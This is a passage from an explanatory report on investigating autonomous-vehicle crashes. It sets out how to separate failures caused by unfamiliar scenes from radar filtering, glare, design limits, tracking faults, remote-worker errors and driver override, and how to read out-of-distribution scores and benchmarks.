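With its best phrase, Grounding DINO also produced 2,540 false alarms, or about 14 per picture. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because a parked car is also an "object" and LostAndFound does not label every item in its pictures. Still, a car could not brake for everything the detector flagged.

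More specific phrases might reduce the false alarms, but someone has to think of them first. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave an open-vocabulary detector phrases written for particular rare scenes, such as "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles". That may work when an analyst has already seen the scene, but Ilyas and colleagues observe that nobody on the road knows in advance what the unknown object will be. If a detector finds the truck after a crash when someone types "overturned truck", the prompt has supplied information that the car did not have.

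Mütze and colleagues also painted thousands of invented objects into the same street scenes. The detector missed almost every object in some scenes and none in most. An object's position in the picture mattered more than its type. An investigator who finds that a detector misses a strange object should therefore test an ordinary one in the same position before attributing the miss to the object's strangeness.

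### Learning to drive from rare scenes

End-to-end models turn camera images into a planned path, often without producing a list of objects. Many recent ones start from a vision-language model because developers hope its general knowledge will help in rare driving situations.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released the WOD-E2E dataset to test such models on rare events. In a trial of the selection method, an automatic filter kept 6,888 of about 6.4 million miles of driving. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of what the filter found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. The dataset has 4,021 short segments in 11 categories, one of which covers animals, furniture, large boxes and similar hazards. This gives outsiders useful evidence that such scenes are rare, though the 0.03% covers all the categories together and comes from one company's vehicles.

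Xu and colleagues score a model by comparing its plan with three paths that human raters marked from 0 to 10. A plan close to one of these paths gets that path's mark. The mark falls steeply as the plan gets further away, but never below 4. In one experiment, training on the rare scenes raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several plans brought it to 7.39. Poutine, the best model they describe from the public leaderboard, scored 7.986 on a separate test.

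These averages can hide serious failures. A model that scored 9 in eight scenes and the minimum of 4 in two would average 8. The scoring also allows a wide margin in where a car stops. When the rated path begins at 40 km/h or more, a plan can be up to 4 metres further along the road than that path after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five, without losing marks. If the rated path stops 3 metres short of a sofa, a plan that drives into the sofa could in principle score the same. The models only plan for recorded scenes, so the test does not show whether a car that had started badly would recover.

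In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how models react to an obstacle. They edited a pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path in real recorded scenes, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow, and compared six models' plans with and without it. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

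Four of the six models barely reacted. Seeing the object raised their share of safe plans by less than 6 percentage points in every test, and usually by less than 1 for pedestrians. The best result when a model saw a standing pedestrian came from Alpamayo 1.5 with the vehicle two seconds away, and 62% of its plans were still unsafe. None of the scenes involved speeds above 40 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 22 metres in two seconds, and hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 8 metres.

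Pedestrians and cars are among the most familiar objects on the road, so an unknown class can't explain these results. The models' training probably lacked situations that required hard braking for something directly ahead. The two Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning before they plan, often mentioned the pedestrian but mostly failed to act on it. They described inserted cars as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases, perhaps because the car ahead is usually moving in their training data.

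A little extra training on edited scenes substantially improved the braking of one of the models, ReCogDrive, including for objects it had not trained on and in fully real scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues changed only the part of the model that produces the path, not the part that processes the images. A model like this could crash into a truck it recognises because its training data lacked examples of needing to brake for one.

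## Ruling out faults that look the same from outside

Before attributing a failure to an unfamiliar scene, an investigator has to consider other faults that can look the same on video. Some leave public traces, such as a warning in the owner's manual, while others appear only in the company's logs.

### Why radar may ignore a stopped vehicle

Radar works out how fast an object is getting closer from the Doppler shift, which is the change in frequency of the returning echo. If the object is standing still, all of that speed comes from the car's own motion, as *RaMOD* (2026), a method for finding moving objects with radar, notes for buildings, guardrails and parked vehicles. *RadarTrack* (2025), which estimates a vehicle's speed from its radar, uses the fact that the Doppler shifts of stationary objects follow a cosine:

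closing speed = *v* × cos θ,

where *v* is the car's speed and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the line to the object.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.56 metres per second) and its radar detects five things 100 metres ahead. The last column shows what remains after the software subtracts the car's own motion.

| Object 100 m ahead | Closing speed | Object's own speed along the beam |
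|---|---|---|
| Overturned truck in the lane | 30.56 m/s | 0 |
| Road sign 5 m above the radar | 30.52 m/s | 0 |
| Guardrail 4 m to the side | 30.53 m/s | 0 |
| Truck crossing at right angles | 30.56 m/s | 0 |
| Car ahead doing 90 km/h | 5.56 m/s | 25 m/s |

The radar speeds of the overturned truck and the sign differ by 0.04 m/s, and only because the two objects are at different angles to the radar. The crossing truck also appears to be standing still, because it is moving across the beam. Only the car ahead appears to be moving, which is why a cruise control that relies on radar can follow traffic well and still ignore a stopped vehicle.

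A car can't brake for every radar echo from a stationary object, since roads have far more signs and guardrails than stopped vehicles. Height would distinguish an overhead sign from a truck, but *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) describes radar's difficulty in telling whether a car could pass under an object. It cites test data from comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events. The sample is tiny, but each such false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla warned that even the concave bottom of a drinks can may look to radar like a large and dangerous object.

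Some software therefore ignores stationary echoes. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), a method for finding false echoes, excludes them because it cannot distinguish false ones from reflections off the ground. Carmakers have made similar choices. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page from a 2022 Ram manual, warns that the adaptive cruise control will not react if the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, because it has never detected the stopped vehicle moving. Suzuki's manual for the Baleno warns that the radar may miss stopped vehicles and may react to bridges and road signs.

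The manual is therefore the first thing to check, and it is free. If such a rule caused the crash, the same model should also fail to slow for ordinary stopped cars, and owners' complaints or a track test can show whether it does. Ford has such a rule for the Mach-E at motorway speeds, and both BlueCruise crashes involved stationary vehicles.

The radar rule is rarely a full explanation, though, because most of these cars also have a camera. A car may brake for a stationary radar echo only if the camera confirms it. The camera might confirm an upright truck but not an overturned one, and in that case the radar rule and the unfamiliar view cause the crash together.

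The possible faults also depend on the car's age. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, so a radar filter could explain the 2020 crash in Taiwan but not a crash involving a Tesla that no longer uses radar. Fortune also reports that radar has serious problems detecting wood and plastic, which could be relevant to the Taiwan crash because, as Templeton noted, the truck's roof was not metal.

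### Glare, fog and dust

A camera can fail to capture an obstacle clearly before any software tries to recognise it. Direct sun can overexpose the image by pushing pixels to their maximum value, as may have happened with the white truck in Taiwan. Fog and dust reduce the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings. Some cars have software that detects when the view is too poor and warns the driver.

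The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, is examining how well that safeguard works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, and it relies only on cameras. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after learning of four crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. It had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone, by the time it closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026.

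NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA also suspects that crashes were undercounted, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for those with FSD engaged.

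NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2,410,002. According to its opening summary of the analysis, published under the same title, NHTSA will test the updated software's ability to detect poor visibility and look at six more incidents. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but it isn't a finding that a defect exists. The analysis was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla another request for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

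The evidence so far is stronger for the late warnings than for the missed vehicles. We can't tell from either summary whether the vehicles had vanished from the camera images or were still visible but the software missed them.

As in Taiwan, outsiders can check whether glare was possible by comparing the sun's position with the car's heading. For example, at 40 degrees north around the equinox, the sun an hour before sunset is about 11 degrees above the horizon and within about 10 degrees of due west. It would be almost straight ahead of a westbound car and behind an eastbound one. Outsiders can also check for fog and dust using weather station records and other drivers' dashcam footage. None of these checks shows what reached the car's own camera, and a bright light deliberately aimed at the lens could wash out the image in the same way as glare.

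### Situations the braking was not designed for

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed under it, shearing off the car's roof and killing the driver.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. NHTSA closed its own inquiry into the car's automatic emergency braking and Autopilot in January 2017, finding that the braking was meant for rear-end collisions and that a crossing truck was outside its expected capabilities.

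Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond reliably to a vehicle crossing from the side, so it might not have acted even if the camera had recognised the trailer perfectly. This removes much of the need for an out-of-distribution (OOD) explanation. The truck's colour, height and shape could still have affected what the camera detected, but they matter only if the car would have braked for an ordinary truck in the same position.

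Design limits also change with the software. In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla announced that radar would become a primary control sensor, able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduces Tesla's explanation that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, can appear to be on a collision course with the car, and that neither map data nor GPS height is accurate enough to rule out a collision. Tesla's cars would therefore record where such objects stood and compare when the software would have braked with what the drivers did.

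If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla's updated Autopilot would treat that place as harmless. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Uses Radar For Safety, Can Exit Highways* calls this a "whitelist" for distinguishing a street sign from a truck crossing the road. At places not on the whitelist, the car should brake. A crash under a whitelisted gantry might therefore have a different cause from an otherwise identical crash a kilometre further on. So the investigator needs the manual and release notes for the software version the car was running when it crashed, not the current ones.

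### Tracking an object without its history

In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's software discarded its record of the pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her label. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal assigned according to its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. After a label change, the software could use only the new class's goal, if that class had one.

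Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. Software that keeps a single track for that long will have recorded clear sideways movement. If the label changes every 0.3 seconds, and each change starts a new track with no recorded movement, no single track will contain more than about 40 centimetres of it.

The NTSB also found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. If the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian and kept that label, it could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. A company's repair is useful evidence because it shows what fault the company thought it had.

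The dashcam video also makes the road look darker than it was. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who returned at the same time of night found visibility considerably better.

The car also slowed from about 45 to 40 mph before it hit her, because it had started slowing for a right turn on its planned route. An outsider could easily mistake that for a late reaction to her.

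Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so unfamiliarity with the road can't explain the crash. A person wheeling a bicycle across the road could still have been an unfamiliar object.

Uber's system automatically switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so it shows that there was time to brake, but not that the Volvo's camera would have recognised her at night.

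To find a tracking fault, an investigator needs the car's list of detected objects over time, with each object's label and predicted path. Outsiders rarely get this list. Some cars show detected objects on a screen, and a passenger's recording of a flickering label would hint at a tracking fault, but the screen may not show everything the planner receives.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

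People can still cause a driverless taxi's errors. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

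Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

On video, this looks much like some earlier incidents that had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces those incidents to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. Waymo had designed the cars to stay out of buses' way. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to drive on. Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles that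 December.

In both cases, a car slows or stops for a bus and then sets off too early. The recall report describes a mistake in prediction and planning, while the January case depended on a person's answer. Someone with only the bus's camera footage might reasonably suspect instead that the car failed to recognise the stop arm. The software version can help distinguish the two cases, since the August release was no longer in use by January. The record of the question and the answer shows conclusively which fault occurred, but only Waymo held it until the NTSB became involved.

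The incidents continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that by 1 December 2025 the Austin school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* dates it to 6 November and gives its number as RQ26006.

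Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA aims to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to a quotation in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so it does not yet treat them as having one explanation. Remote workers' mistakes may account for some of them, but the January case is only one documented example.

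A car that slows and then carries on has often detected something. NHTSA (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. That pattern suggests a wrong response more than a missed hazard, but it isn't proof, because a car may slow for an unrelated reason, such as the planned right turn at Tempe.

### Driver override and inattention

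A driver can stop a working system from braking. In many cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control, as happened in a 2019 Tesla crash at Key Largo, Florida. The perception system may then detect the obstacle in time without affecting the car's speed, which looks from the roadside like a failure to detect it. A rise in speed, or a speed above the cruise setting, would suggest that the driver was pressing the accelerator, but pedal data is much stronger evidence.

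An operator's inattention does not explain why the car itself failed. In the Tempe crash, a camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

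### Where these faults overlap with unfamiliar inputs

Fog can be a sensor fault and an unfamiliar condition at once. If the fog is so thick that the camera's image contains no usable trace of a truck, no amount of training would have let the model detect the truck from that image. If the truck is faintly visible, a model trained on plenty of foggy images might have detected it, so the failure is at least partly due to unfamiliarity.

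An investigator can distinguish these faults by checking whether a person can find the truck in the original camera frames, and whether detectors trained with and without foggy images can. Video compressed by a website is a poor substitute because compression removes the faint detail this test depends on. The same test works for glare, except where pixels have reached their maximum value and the detail is lost.

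Tracking faults overlap with OOD inputs too. An unfamiliar object can make the labels change, and a tracker that discards the object's history when they do can then cause a crash. It helps to ask whether fixing only one of these faults would have prevented the crash. At Tempe, either a better tracker or stable labels might have saved the woman, even with the other fault left in place. When either fix would have been enough, naming only one fault as the cause is misleading.

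The overlap is harder to judge in the case of the remote worker in Austin. The car had sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. This may have been a routine check, or the software may have had low confidence because the view was unusual. The worker's answer was wrong in either case. Fixed design limits and driver override overlap least, because they can prevent braking for an object that the software recognises correctly.

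The table lists the rival causes alongside the OOD explanation.

| Cause | What it predicts in public evidence | Private record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or scene | The same model of car responds to an ordinary object in the same place but misses the unusual one, even in clear weather | Camera frames and the detector's raw scores, plus the training set |
| Radar rule against stationary objects | The manual warns of it, and the car also fails to slow for ordinary stopped vehicles | Radar detections before and after filtering |
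| Glare, fog or dust | The sun was low and ahead, or weather records show fog or dust; the car copes with the same object on a clear day | Original camera frames and the log of visibility warnings |
| Design limit | The manual or a regulator's finding excludes the situation; ordinary vehicles in the same position get no braking either | Design specification, and a log with the object detected but no request to brake |
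| Tracking or prediction fault | The car responds late or wrongly to something long in view; a later recall or update changes tracking or prediction | Object list over time, with labels, tracks and predicted paths |
| Remote worker's error | A driverless car stops, waits and then proceeds wrongly | The question, the images the worker saw and the answer, with times |
| Driver override | Speed holds or rises towards the obstacle; the driver may admit to pressing the pedal | Pedal positions and the state of each system |
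| Driver inattention | The driver brakes late or not at all while others avoid the obstacle | Cabin video and phone records, which still leave the car's own failure unexplained |

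## Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

When the rival causes do not explain a crash, the investigator still needs evidence that the scene was unfamiliar. An OOD score is a number computed from a model's outputs or internal features. In this section, a higher score means that the input looks less like the model's training data. Anyone can compute such a score by running a public model on crash footage, but interpreting it is harder.

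Most research on road scenes scores individual pixels, starting from semantic segmentation, in which a model gives each pixel a class such as road, sky or car. Some methods score a detector's boxes instead, but they can't flag an object that has no box. When Ilyas and colleagues tested one of these methods, VOS, on the RoadObstacle photographs, it found only 16 of the 557 obstacles because the detector proposed so few boxes. A segmentation model scores every pixel, so it may flag an object that a detector misses.

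### Three formulas

The simplest measure, maximum softmax probability, uses the model's confidence:

OOD score = 1 − the largest softmax share.

If the model gives a pixel 60% for "road" and less for every other class, the score is 0.4.

The energy score uses the raw scores *s*ⱼ directly:

energy = −ln(the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all classes *j*).

When one class's raw score is much higher than the others, the energy is close to the negative of that score. Training usually produces a large raw score for the correct class, so familiar inputs tend to have strongly negative energies.

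| Raw scores for three classes | Largest softmax share | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | about −10 |
| 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | about −4 |

The leading class is ahead by 8 and 9 in both rows. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so only the energy distinguishes the two inputs. An energy of −4 stands out if nearly all ordinary pixels have energies below −8, but it means little if distant cars often produce −4 too.

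A feature-distance score uses the numbers inside the network instead of its final output. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure novelty with the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**x** · **μ**ₖ) ÷ (‖**x**‖ ‖**μ**ₖ‖).

Here **x** is the list of features for one small patch of the image, **μ**ₖ is the average list for class *k* in the training set, and the score is the distance from **x** to the nearest class average. The network produces 1,024 features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, but this example uses only two. If the average for "truck" is (3, 4), a patch with features (4, 3) is at a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and a patch with features (4, −3) is at a distance of 1. An outsider can compute the class averages for a public model, but not for the car's model.

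### Outlier exposure and masks

Outlier exposure trains a model on examples of "unknown" objects. Hölle and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them at random into Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes recorded mostly in Germany. They then trained a small classifier to tell the pasted objects from the original scene. If the classifier gives a patch a probability *p* of being an outlier, the OOD score is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

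Such a classifier can be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. Hölle and colleagues demonstrated this with numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves. A standard classifier was least certain in the middle, where it had plenty of data, and more certain far out, where it had almost none. Their version also estimates how much evidence it has, and becomes less certain where data are scarce.

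Pasted objects also bring their own textures into the picture, which a model may learn to spot. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the lane but looks the same in both places. They therefore made over 6,000 training pictures by moving objects that already belonged to street scenes onto the road.

An overturned truck poses a similar problem because all its materials are familiar. Hölle and colleagues report that their method does not flag parts of trailers and tyres, since vehicles in Cityscapes have them too. So a low score on part of an overturned truck does not mean that the model recognised a truck.

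Mask-based methods score whole regions. The model proposes masks, which are outlines of regions, and gives each one a class and a confidence. A pixel gets a low OOD score if a confident mask, such as one for "road", covers it, and a high score if none does. This produces less speckle than scoring pixels separately, but Hölle and colleagues warn that it can mark a whole normal region as unknown or miss a small object.

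In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) look for holes in the area that the model recognises as road. A vision-language model then checks whether each hole looks like a known class, such as a car. The method needs no retraining and its code is public, so an outside investigator could use it.

### What the benchmarks contain

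Researchers compare these methods on a few small collections of images. One of them, SegmentMeIfYouCan, has two tracks. *SAFe* (2026), which presents another segmentation method, describes one track as covering larger objects anywhere in the scene and the other as covering small obstacles on the road. Yan and Elger give the image counts.

| Benchmark | Images | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Anomaly Track | 110 | Animals, unusual vehicles and other large objects |
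| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Obstacle Track | 357 | Small objects on the road, some at night or in bad weather |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 for validation | Real objects placed on streets, from the Lost and Found dataset |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 for validation | Objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | Animals, rocks, debris |

All of these benchmarks define an unfamiliar object as one outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes. "Truck" is one of the 19, so an overturned truck counts as normal, and a method that flagged it would score worse. The benchmarks measure how well a method finds new kinds of object, which is only indirect evidence of how it handles a familiar object in a strange position.

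Both of the usual measures start by ranking all the pixels from highest to lowest OOD score. Suppose three out of ten pixels are unfamiliar, and they rank first, third and sixth.

Average precision (AP) measures how well a method ranks unfamiliar pixels above normal ones. For each unfamiliar pixel, it takes the share of pixels from the top of the ranking through that pixel that are unfamiliar, then averages these shares. If three unfamiliar pixels rank first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the AP is 72%. A perfect ranking would score 100%.

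FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so a lower value is better. With only three unfamiliar pixels, the method has to catch all three. At that threshold it also flags three of the seven normal pixels, so its FPR95 is 43%.

### The best results and how far they vary

The simple formulas do badly on most of these benchmarks. In Yan and Elger's comparison, maximum softmax probability has an FPR95 of 60% on the Anomaly Track and 68% on Road Anomaly, but only 3.8% on the Obstacle Track. The Mahalanobis distance, an older feature-distance score, has an FPR95 of 86% on the Anomaly Track. PEBAL, which combines an energy score with outlier exposure, has an AP of 92% on Fishyscapes Static but 10% on the Obstacle Track.

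Newer methods are much better. The table gives AP followed by FPR95, in percent, for LARAD, PixOOD (another method published in 2026) and the method of Hölle and colleagues.

| Benchmark | LARAD | PixOOD | Hölle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Track | 96.59 / 2.51 | 68.88 / 54.33 | 94.19 / 5.82 |
| Obstacle Track | 90.61 / 0.07 | 88.90 / 0.30 | 91.07 / 0.19 |
| Road Anomaly | 94.13 / 3.96 | 96.39 / 4.30 | 92.95 / 4.81 |
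| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.81 / 11.58 | 93.55 / 0.54 | not reported |
| Fishyscapes Static | 97.97 / 0.04 | not reported | 95.44 / 0.49 |

PixOOD has the highest AP of the three on Road Anomaly, but it flags more than half of the normal pixels on the Anomaly Track, which has similar contents. LARAD's FPR95 is 0.07% on one set of small obstacles and 11.58% on another, Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated objects. An investigator who runs only one method could therefore reach the wrong conclusion because the method works poorly on that type of scene.

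Hölle and colleagues had the most consistent results. Their FPR95 averaged 2.5% over five datasets (the fifth was a version of Lost and Found), compared with 4.4% for the same set-up with a standard classifier. They call 2.5% the lowest average among leading methods, but most of the other methods' averages cover only two to four of the datasets.

Small differences between methods are not reliable either, because papers report different figures for the same method. Mu and colleagues claim the best results on Fishyscapes Static, listing the earlier method UNO at 95.8% AP. Hölle and colleagues list UNO at 98.0%, slightly above LARAD's 97.97%.

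Even when a reported gain is large, at least some of it may come from the choice of baseline. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that adding language-based features to a model called Mask2Anomaly raised its AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%, but Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly without those features at 69.4%.

Methods that score lidar points need more improvement. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with eight cameras and reached an AP of 35.67% and an FPR95 of 10.61% on a benchmark of real road hazards. The lidar-only method it started from had an AP of 27.54%.

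### FPR95 in a single frame

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector wrongly flags about 20,000 pixels in every two-megapixel frame, because nearly all the pixels are normal. If the hazard is a box that covers 50 by 50 pixels, catching 95% of it adds 2,375 correctly flagged pixels, so about nine in ten flagged pixels are false.

LARAD's false-positive rate of 0.07% on the Obstacle Track means about 1,500 false pixels per frame, and its rate of 11.58% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found means about 240,000. The imbalance is even greater for lidar. At the 95% setting, the method of Zhang and colleagues flagged 20.55 million normal points over 1,960 scans, or roughly 10,500 per scan. Those scans contained 87,499 hazard points, so fewer than one in 200 flagged points was on a hazard.

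FPR95 measures false positives by pixel rather than by alarm, regardless of where they are in the image. Twenty thousand wrongly flagged pixels could stop the car if they formed one patch in the lane, but would do no harm along the edge of the sky. Object-level tests are more informative here. On LostAndFound, a detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained with an extra class for unknown objects found 1,245 of 1,928 objects and raised 2,565 false alarms, or about two for every object found.

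The threshold matters just as much. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which a low threshold captures the whole unfamiliar object but also flags much of the background. A higher threshold leaves the background unflagged but misses part of the object. An investigator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the crash can change whether the truck is flagged, so investigators should set the threshold beforehand on ordinary footage.

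### What a high score on crash footage proves

An OOD score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The best baseline is ordinary traffic filmed by the same camera, ideally in the minutes before the crash. If the pixels on the truck score higher than 99.9% of those on earlier traffic, the truck is unusual for that model. If the whole frame scores high, the cause is probably the camera's position, the video compression or the look of the country's roads.

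This is a real risk with crash footage. Ilyas and colleagues found that their detectors did worse on pictures from the web, where the viewpoint and object sizes differ from those in a car camera's footage. For two of their three detectors, adding training pictures from Cityscapes improved results on LostAndFound by 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points. Both datasets come from the same country and camera set-up. Adding a more varied American dataset gained only about one point more.

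The public footage of the Taiwan crash comes from roadside cameras, so any unfamiliarity score computed from it would be based on a view of the truck that the Tesla's cameras never had.

Even if the dashcam footage is good and the truck clearly stands out, this shows only that the scene is unfamiliar to the stand-in model, not that it was unfamiliar to the car's own model. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, and a manufacturer can collect far more. Mu and colleagues report that LARAD wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains because its training scenes contained nothing like them, but a manufacturer's training set could easily include mountains.

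A high score can also mean that an object is rare in the training data rather than absent. Hölle and colleagues note that earlier methods often mistake infrequent known classes, such as bicycles, for unknown ones. With outlier exposure, a high score may mean that the object resembles one of the pasted examples, which the model was trained to treat as unknown.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a scene was unfamiliar to the car when the models are more independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a public model flags 80% of the scenes that are unfamiliar to the car and 40% of those that are familiar to it. A flag then doubles the odds that the scene was unfamiliar, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. Three flags from fully independent models would raise it to 89%, but three flags from models that always agree would raise it only to 67%.

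Public models are often closer to the second case. LARAD, PixOOD and the method of Hölle and colleagues all build on the same pretrained image model, DINOv2, and many methods train on Cityscapes and take their outliers from COCO. An investigator should therefore choose models that were trained on different street scenes and outliers and that build on different networks. If all of them flag the truck but not ordinary vehicles nearby, such views are more likely to be scarce in driving data generally.

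Even full agreement can't rule out that the manufacturer had deliberately collected examples of overturned trucks. No public study appears to measure how often stand-in models agree with a production car's software, so there are no real figures to replace the invented 80% and 40%.

A low unfamiliarity score is weak evidence that the scene was familiar to the car's model. As with the trailer parts, a model can fail to recognise an object even when every part of it is familiar. The investigator should therefore report a low score only as a failure to detect unfamiliarity.

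### Running a monitor inside the car

A car could compute an OOD score while driving and respond when it rises. Suppliers are interested in this. Ilyas works at Aptiv, a car-parts supplier, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a review that focuses on road obstacles, has two authors at Continental, another supplier. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular car has such a monitor.

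Processing speed is probably not the main obstacle. LARAD processes 13.8 frames a second, and the lidar and camera method of Zhang and colleagues processes 21.8. A car at 110 km/h travels about 2.2 metres in the time LARAD takes for one frame. Both frame rates come from a powerful desktop graphics card, though, and Mu and colleagues leave running LARAD on a small onboard computer to future work. Some of the methods they compare it with take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per frame on other hardware, during which the car travels 6 to 11 metres.

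Range is a bigger concern on motorways. Zhang and colleagues tested only points between 2.5 and 50 metres away, but a car at 110 km/h needs about 67 metres to stop under firm braking, not counting any delay before braking. If the monitor works only within 50 metres, the car could slow down before impact but not stop in time.

None of these studies connected a monitor to a car's brakes. The safe response would depend on the system. A Level 2 car could alert the driver or slow down early, and a driverless taxi could slow down and ask a remote worker. Slowing gently for a false alarm does little harm, but braking hard in fast traffic can cause a rear-end crash.

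False alarms must therefore be very rare. Suppose a company accepts one false emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres. At 100 km/h, that distance takes 100 hours, and a monitor that checks ten frames a second would make 3.6 million checks in that time.

A monitor can get closer to that rate by ignoring everything outside the car's path and by waiting until an object has scored high for several frames. The first rule would remove LARAD's distant mountains, but not a carriage in the lane ahead. The second removes flickering errors but delays the warning, and a car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres in half a second. Drivers may also start ignoring a warning that is usually wrong.

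A company can instead raise the threshold until false alarms become rare. So a car that drove into an overturned truck without reacting may still have had a monitor, and the monitor may have scored the truck just below the threshold.

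## Reproducing the failure on stand-in models and on the same car

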